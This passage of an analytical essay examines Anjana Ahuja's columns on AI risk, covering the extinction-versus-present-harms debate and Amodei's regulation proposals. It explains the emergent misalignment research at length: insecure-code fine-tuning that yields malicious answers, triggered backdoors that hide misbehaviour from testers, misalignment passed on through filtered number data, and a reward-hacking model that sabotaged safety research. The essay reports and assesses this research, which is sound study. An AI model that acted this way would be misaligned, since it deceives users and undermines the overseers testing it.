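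The authors find the premise about investment unconvincing. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also have caused the worry about extinction. They add that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The point about ChatGPT is still a good one, because two things that rise together may have a common cause.

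Philanthropy is harder to assess. The money Open Philanthropy has given to longtermist projects could have paid for many audits of hospital software, but a donor who cares most about future generations might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics. Similarly, work on present harms loses a researcher when a specialist in algorithmic bias switches to studying extinction, but not when a physicist does. Totals for spending or staff can't show whether concern about extinction takes resources from present harms without some idea of what these donors and researchers would have done instead.

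Governments did take up extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes that existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This must have taken some officials' time. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for systems used in hiring and credit as well as for the most powerful general-purpose models.

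The companies' current policy proposals are better evidence for Ahuja. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five elements of a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. A hospital program that predicts costs from insurance claims is far less advanced, so these rules would probably not cover it. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), opens with a list of risks that includes loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Economic disruption overlaps with Ahuja's concern about jobs, but bias is not on the list.

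A legislature that took its agenda from Amodei could easily overlook the patients in Obermeyer's study. Congress hasn't done this so far, mainly because it hasn't acted on his agenda either. VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after his first essay, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

### Guardians of humanity

Amodei now fits Ahuja's description of a guardian better than the people she named in 2023. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry safer, which makes the danger of AI a reason for such a company to build it. Recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice would tell its rivals so, and the rivals would copy the practice. He says this works best when Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up.

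He also wants outsiders to have power over the company. According to VandeHei and Allen, his proposals would let the government block training or releases and make laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, 30 November 2026, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Demis Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control. People who only wanted the public to trust them would have little reason to ask for inspectors.

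David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but companies making many small custom models cannot. He had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy in September, when he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

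Sacks shares Ahuja's suspicion of the people giving the warnings. But he wants fewer rules, while she worries that hardly anyone understands AI well enough to regulate it. His argument is strongest against audits of every model, however small, and weaker against the waiting period, which would mostly bind the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

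Events in Washington are mixed evidence for the guardian claim. After Amodei's first essay in September, the leaders of the other big laboratories backed a slower pace within "nine startling hours" (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). By the end of the month the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. This is much what Ahuja feared, since the people who gave the warning were now in charge of the response. Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, had objected to that arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

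But the warnings don't seem to have earned the executives much trust. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

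The accusation of safety branding is close to Ahuja's guardian claim, and Émile Torres is among those who signed the accusation, listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". The signers from outside the industry include law professors, mathematicians, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Some of the signers from within it run their own AI companies and may be glad to see Anthropic criticised. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the organisers' more specific charges, including that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

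Yet the organiser was the Center for AI Safety, which also published the 2023 extinction statement. Torres's fellow signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the danger of superintelligent AI. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed too. The statement cites Anthropic's own warning that self-improving AI could escape human control, and criticises the company for racing to build it anyway. This counts against Ahuja's reading, because people who fear extinction are using that fear to argue that AI executives should not be humanity's guardians.

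### An inevitable path

Ahuja's inevitability claim fits some of what Amodei has written. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he calls humanity's encounter with powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In November he still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. On this view, somebody will build powerful AI, and the remaining choice is who builds it and how carefully.

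Amodei treats the arrival of powerful AI as more or less settled, but not its speed or its consequences. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risk depends on the choices of developers and societies. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Karpf disputes that even the arrival of powerful AI is settled, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what companies can profit from.

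However, the idea that someone will build AI anyway comes from beliefs about competition with rival companies and with China, not from talk of extinction. An executive could hold those beliefs while thinking AI perfectly safe. Many people who expect catastrophe draw the opposite conclusion, that AI development can be stopped. The 2023 pause letter and Yudkowsky's call for a halt both depend on that belief, and the leaders of several groups campaigning for a pause signed the MisAnthropic Statement. VandeHei and Allen report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now want their companies to stop training new top models.

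## Ahuja's own warnings about dangerous AI

In her column *How AI models can optimise for malice*, which QOSHE dates to 3 September 2025, Ahuja warned about emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear in a model after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow task. Researchers had fine-tuned a large language model to write computer code with security holes. It then began giving violent and illegal answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that an unhappy wife could hire a hitman to kill her husband, and that Nazis would make fine dinner guests.

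Much of the column is about how unexpected this result was. Owain Evans, who leads the nonprofit Truthful AI and ran the research with Jan Betley, told Ahuja he at first thought it was a mistake. She reports that the team polled AI experts before publishing and none predicted it. Anna Soligo, an AI researcher at Imperial College London who helped to replicate the finding, told her that scientists' understanding of these models "isn't sufficient to anticipate other dangerous behavioural changes".

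Ahuja concludes that "current AI safety protocols cannot reliably prevent digital assistants from going rogue", and that this should worry people as the world rushes to give machines more power and autonomy. She admits that the misbehaviour so far seems "almost cartoonish". When asked to name an inspiring AI from science fiction, one of the models chose AM, which tortures the last few humans on a ruined Earth in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Ahuja ends by reversing Ellison's title, writing "We have mouths and we must scream."

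### The experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, describe the original experiment, which they had reported in a February 2025 preprint, and add several new ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code that contained a vulnerability. None of the requests mentioned security, and no comment in the code warned the user. As the researchers had expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

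They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o itself scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and they discarded answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

A model fine-tuned on secure code did not turn malicious, so training on code is not enough to cause the change. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. Slipping a security hole into the work of someone who trusts you is malicious in a way that supplying one on request usually isn't.

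They also jailbroke models by fine-tuning them to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied but were not comparably malicious in their other answers, while the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. This fits the odd behavior in Ahuja's column, where the model refused to give a recipe for napalm but told someone short of cash to rob lone, distracted people.

OpenAI's researchers have an explanation for why training a model on insecure code can also make its answers on other subjects, such as dinner parties, malicious. According to Betley and colleagues, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity inside a model into recognisable features, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to coding. A language model has learned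 from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and on this account the fine-tuning makes it play a villain more often. Ahuja, quoting OpenAI, calls this character a "bad boy persona".

The same researchers found that further training on a small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different narrow subject. They also found that mixed training examples caused the problem only if at least 75% of the code was insecure. Ahuja mentions the retraining in one sentence, where OpenAI says it can steer a model "back towards virtue", and doesn't discuss what this means for her alarm. A developer who notices the problem can apparently reduce it a good deal with little extra training, so noticing it is the harder part.

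### How well her summary matches the paper

Ahuja's figure of about one in five misaligned answers is correct, but it applies to eight questions the researchers selected and is weak evidence of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practical situations.

Her title is less accurate. She also writes in the column that models "can end up optimising for malice", but Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and say this distinguishes it from earlier kinds of misalignment. A system optimising for malice would choose whatever did the most damage, and it would be foolish to announce that AI should enslave humanity. The fine-tuned models behave more like someone with a nasty character than someone with a plan. They could still hurt people, but many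 people who fear extinction have a different danger in mind, an AI that pursues a hidden goal.

She calls the training material "essentially sloppy programming code" and does not mention the comparison in which users asked for the insecure code. A reader could easily conclude that careless data of any kind will corrupt a model, which is still an open question because most of the training sets that have produced the effect were at least partly written by other models. OpenAI did produce broad misalignment by training models on incorrect answers written by people, but those models also tended to become incoherent.

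The column is also a little misleading about numbers. Ahuja says that fine-tuning on "evil" numbers such as 666 and 911 made models wicked, which suggests that the researchers chose the numbers for their sinister meanings. Instead, they told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and its answers often included sinister ones. They then removed the instruction from the 14,927 sequences they used for training. The fine-tuned models misbehaved most when the researchers worded their questions to resemble the training examples.

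A later experiment suggests that the sinister numbers may not be needed. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a misaligned "teacher" by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. This is more worrying than Ahuja's version, because a person checking the data for suspicious numbers would find nothing wrong.

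Ahuja presumably learned of the poll of experts in her conversation with Evans, since Betley and colleagues write only that the first findings surprised "even" researchers in the field.

### Whether assistants could go "rogue"

Her statement about safety protocols is the boldest in the column, and how well the evidence supports it depends on what "going rogue" means. The broad misalignment surprised the researchers, but it appeared only after they had deliberately trained models on thousands of bad examples. Their experiments don't show that an ordinary assistant would become broadly misaligned without such training. But companies commonly fine-tune models for narrow jobs, and Betley and colleagues point out that a company could produce a misaligned model this way by accident, or that an attacker could do it deliberately by tampering with the training data.

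Some of their results do support her doubts about testing. They produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who didn't know the trigger could run the eight questions and see nothing wrong. Even without a trigger, models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of code, and some that had seemed fine on the ordinary questions then failed.

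The rate also rises with ability, from close to zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues tracked another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, through its training to see whether they could stop training after it had learned the coding task but before it began giving malicious answers. They concluded that this probably wouldn't work.

They also tested whether the usual safety training caused the misalignment, since teaching a model what good behaviour looks like might also teach it the opposite. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen that had never had this training. It answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a small web program, but it too became misaligned. OpenAI found that the effect was stronger in models without safety training. Current methods therefore seem to give some protection, and Ahuja's phrase "cannot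 reliably prevent" is fair only because it includes the word "reliably".

The evidence closest to "going rogue" comes from a model's actions rather than just its answers to questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, Evans described a model that Anthropic had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. The model's misbehaviour spread well beyond cheating, and when Anthropic set it to work on real code used for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. This was an experiment, but models can also learn to cheat on tasks in normal training, without anyone giving them malicious examples.

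Nobody foresaw emergent misalignment, but research since the column has made it somewhat easier to explain and predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. The model's internal activity after reading only the question, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answers would be after the fine-tuning. They also found that the fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, which helps explain why the misalignment spreads.

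They are also learning to prevent it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues on fine-tuning with an added penalty, called a KL-divergence loss, which grows as the model's answers move away from those it gave before. The aim is to teach the model the narrow task without changing the rest of its behaviour. As the paper's title indicates, though, directly altering a model's internal activity while it runs can also cause emergent misalignment.

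### The column on AI's feelings

*Should we be fretting over AI's feelings?*, Ahuja's Financial Times article of 13 November 2024, discusses a report by researchers at the think-tank Eleos AI and several academics, including the philosophers David Chalmers and Jonathan Birch. The report argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be conscious or capable of acting on their own goals, and would then matter morally. It recommends that companies take the issue seriously, that scientists look for ways to investigate it, and that governments start preparing, perhaps with citizens' assemblies.

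Ahuja finds the idea of conscious machines outlandish at first sight but doesn't dismiss it. She argues that because scientists don't fully understand how consciousness arises in brains, they can't be sure it will never arise in machines. She quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely but that creating it would be an "ethical catastrophe", because it might bring new kinds of suffering on an industrial scale. Given the stakes, she finds it remarkable that there isn't more outside oversight of where the technology is heading.

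Her main, more immediate worry is that as companies make their systems more humanlike, people could be "duped at scale" into caring for machines that can't care for them, and have less care left for each other. As an example of this humanlike design, she mentions Anthropic's efforts to train traits such as thoughtfulness into its model. She says she worries less about machines gaining the capacity to feel than about humans "losing the capacity to care".

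As in 2023, she considers a speculative danger and then turns to a more immediate one that companies are causing, but this time she treats the speculative danger much more fairly. In 2023 she quoted Torres on a future containing trillions of "digital people" as part of a set of weird beliefs held by the rich and clever. Eighteen months later she discussed the moral status of digital minds, drawing on philosophers who take it seriously.

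No column by Ahuja on AI and biological weapons has turned up, nor has one on AI risk published since February 2026, though either may exist. QOSHE also lists a June 2025 column on whether ChatGPT could win a Fields Medal, the mathematics prize, and a December 2025 column on putting AI data centres in space. The headlines alone don't show what she argued.

### Did she change her mind?

The two columns on AI's dangers sound very different:

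| Subject | May 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "fuzzy future problems such as existential risk" | "unpredictable and potentially dangerous failure modes" |
| Present-day AI | an "errant infant" that commits "social injustices" | "highly capable intelligent systems being deployed in high-stakes settings" |
| AI safety | a career some effective altruists consider "a smart gambit" | the focus of the nonprofit behind the research |
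| Raising the alarm | "distracts from the real harms racking up today" | "we must scream" |

The case that she changed her mind rests partly on her tone. In *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries*, she joked that there is no better way of doing good than "saving our species from a robopocalypse". She took the closing line of her 2025 column from a story about an AI that has nearly wiped out humanity. She doesn't mention biased algorithms, misinformation or lost jobs in that column. If talk of dangerous AI takes attention from such harms, as she claimed in 2023, her 2025 column presumably does too.

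In 2023, however, she wrote that people with a stake in AI were dwelling on a distant catastrophe, not that AI was safe. In 2025 she reported an experiment on models that people were already using, and she didn't predict extinction. Someone can distrust Elon Musk's warnings and still believe a result that several laboratories have reproduced, including OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to hope the result was wrong.

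She had also reported Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can properly test an all-purpose AI for safety. Emergent misalignment is a good example, because someone checking a model that writes code would have had little reason to ask it about dinner guests. If she accepted their argument in 2023, the experiment gave her more reason to believe it.

The reading that Ahuja is consistent is the better one overall, but it doesn't quite fit the end of her 2025 column. The experiments show that fine-tuned models give alarming answers. Ahuja then warns that powerful systems could fail dangerously in high-stakes settings, which is a reasonable fear but also a forecast. Her forecast is about the near future and has better evidence behind it than the apocalypse she mocked, but she still made it before anyone had been hurt.

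She also seems to have warmed to AI safety as a field. She respectfully describes Truthful AI as a nonprofit "focused on AI safety" and doesn't ask about anyone's motives, although an organisation that studies dangerous AI has something to gain from alarming results. Truthful AI has fairly close links to the world she criticised. Evans used to work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which she had named in 2023. She says "AI researchers in London" contributed, and one of the London institutions on the paper is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group with roots in effective altruism that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. The group's *Research Agenda* lists the study among its work on "preventing malevolent AI".

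These links complicate Ahuja's earlier argument that the bundle's concern with the future drew attention away from the faults of existing systems, because people from that world found a serious fault in an existing system while studying how well models understand their own workings. Ahuja doesn't discuss this in the 2025 column, or mention the 2023 one. She may have explained the difference elsewhere, but not in these three columns. The links don't make the experiment less sound, since the researchers published their data and others could check it.
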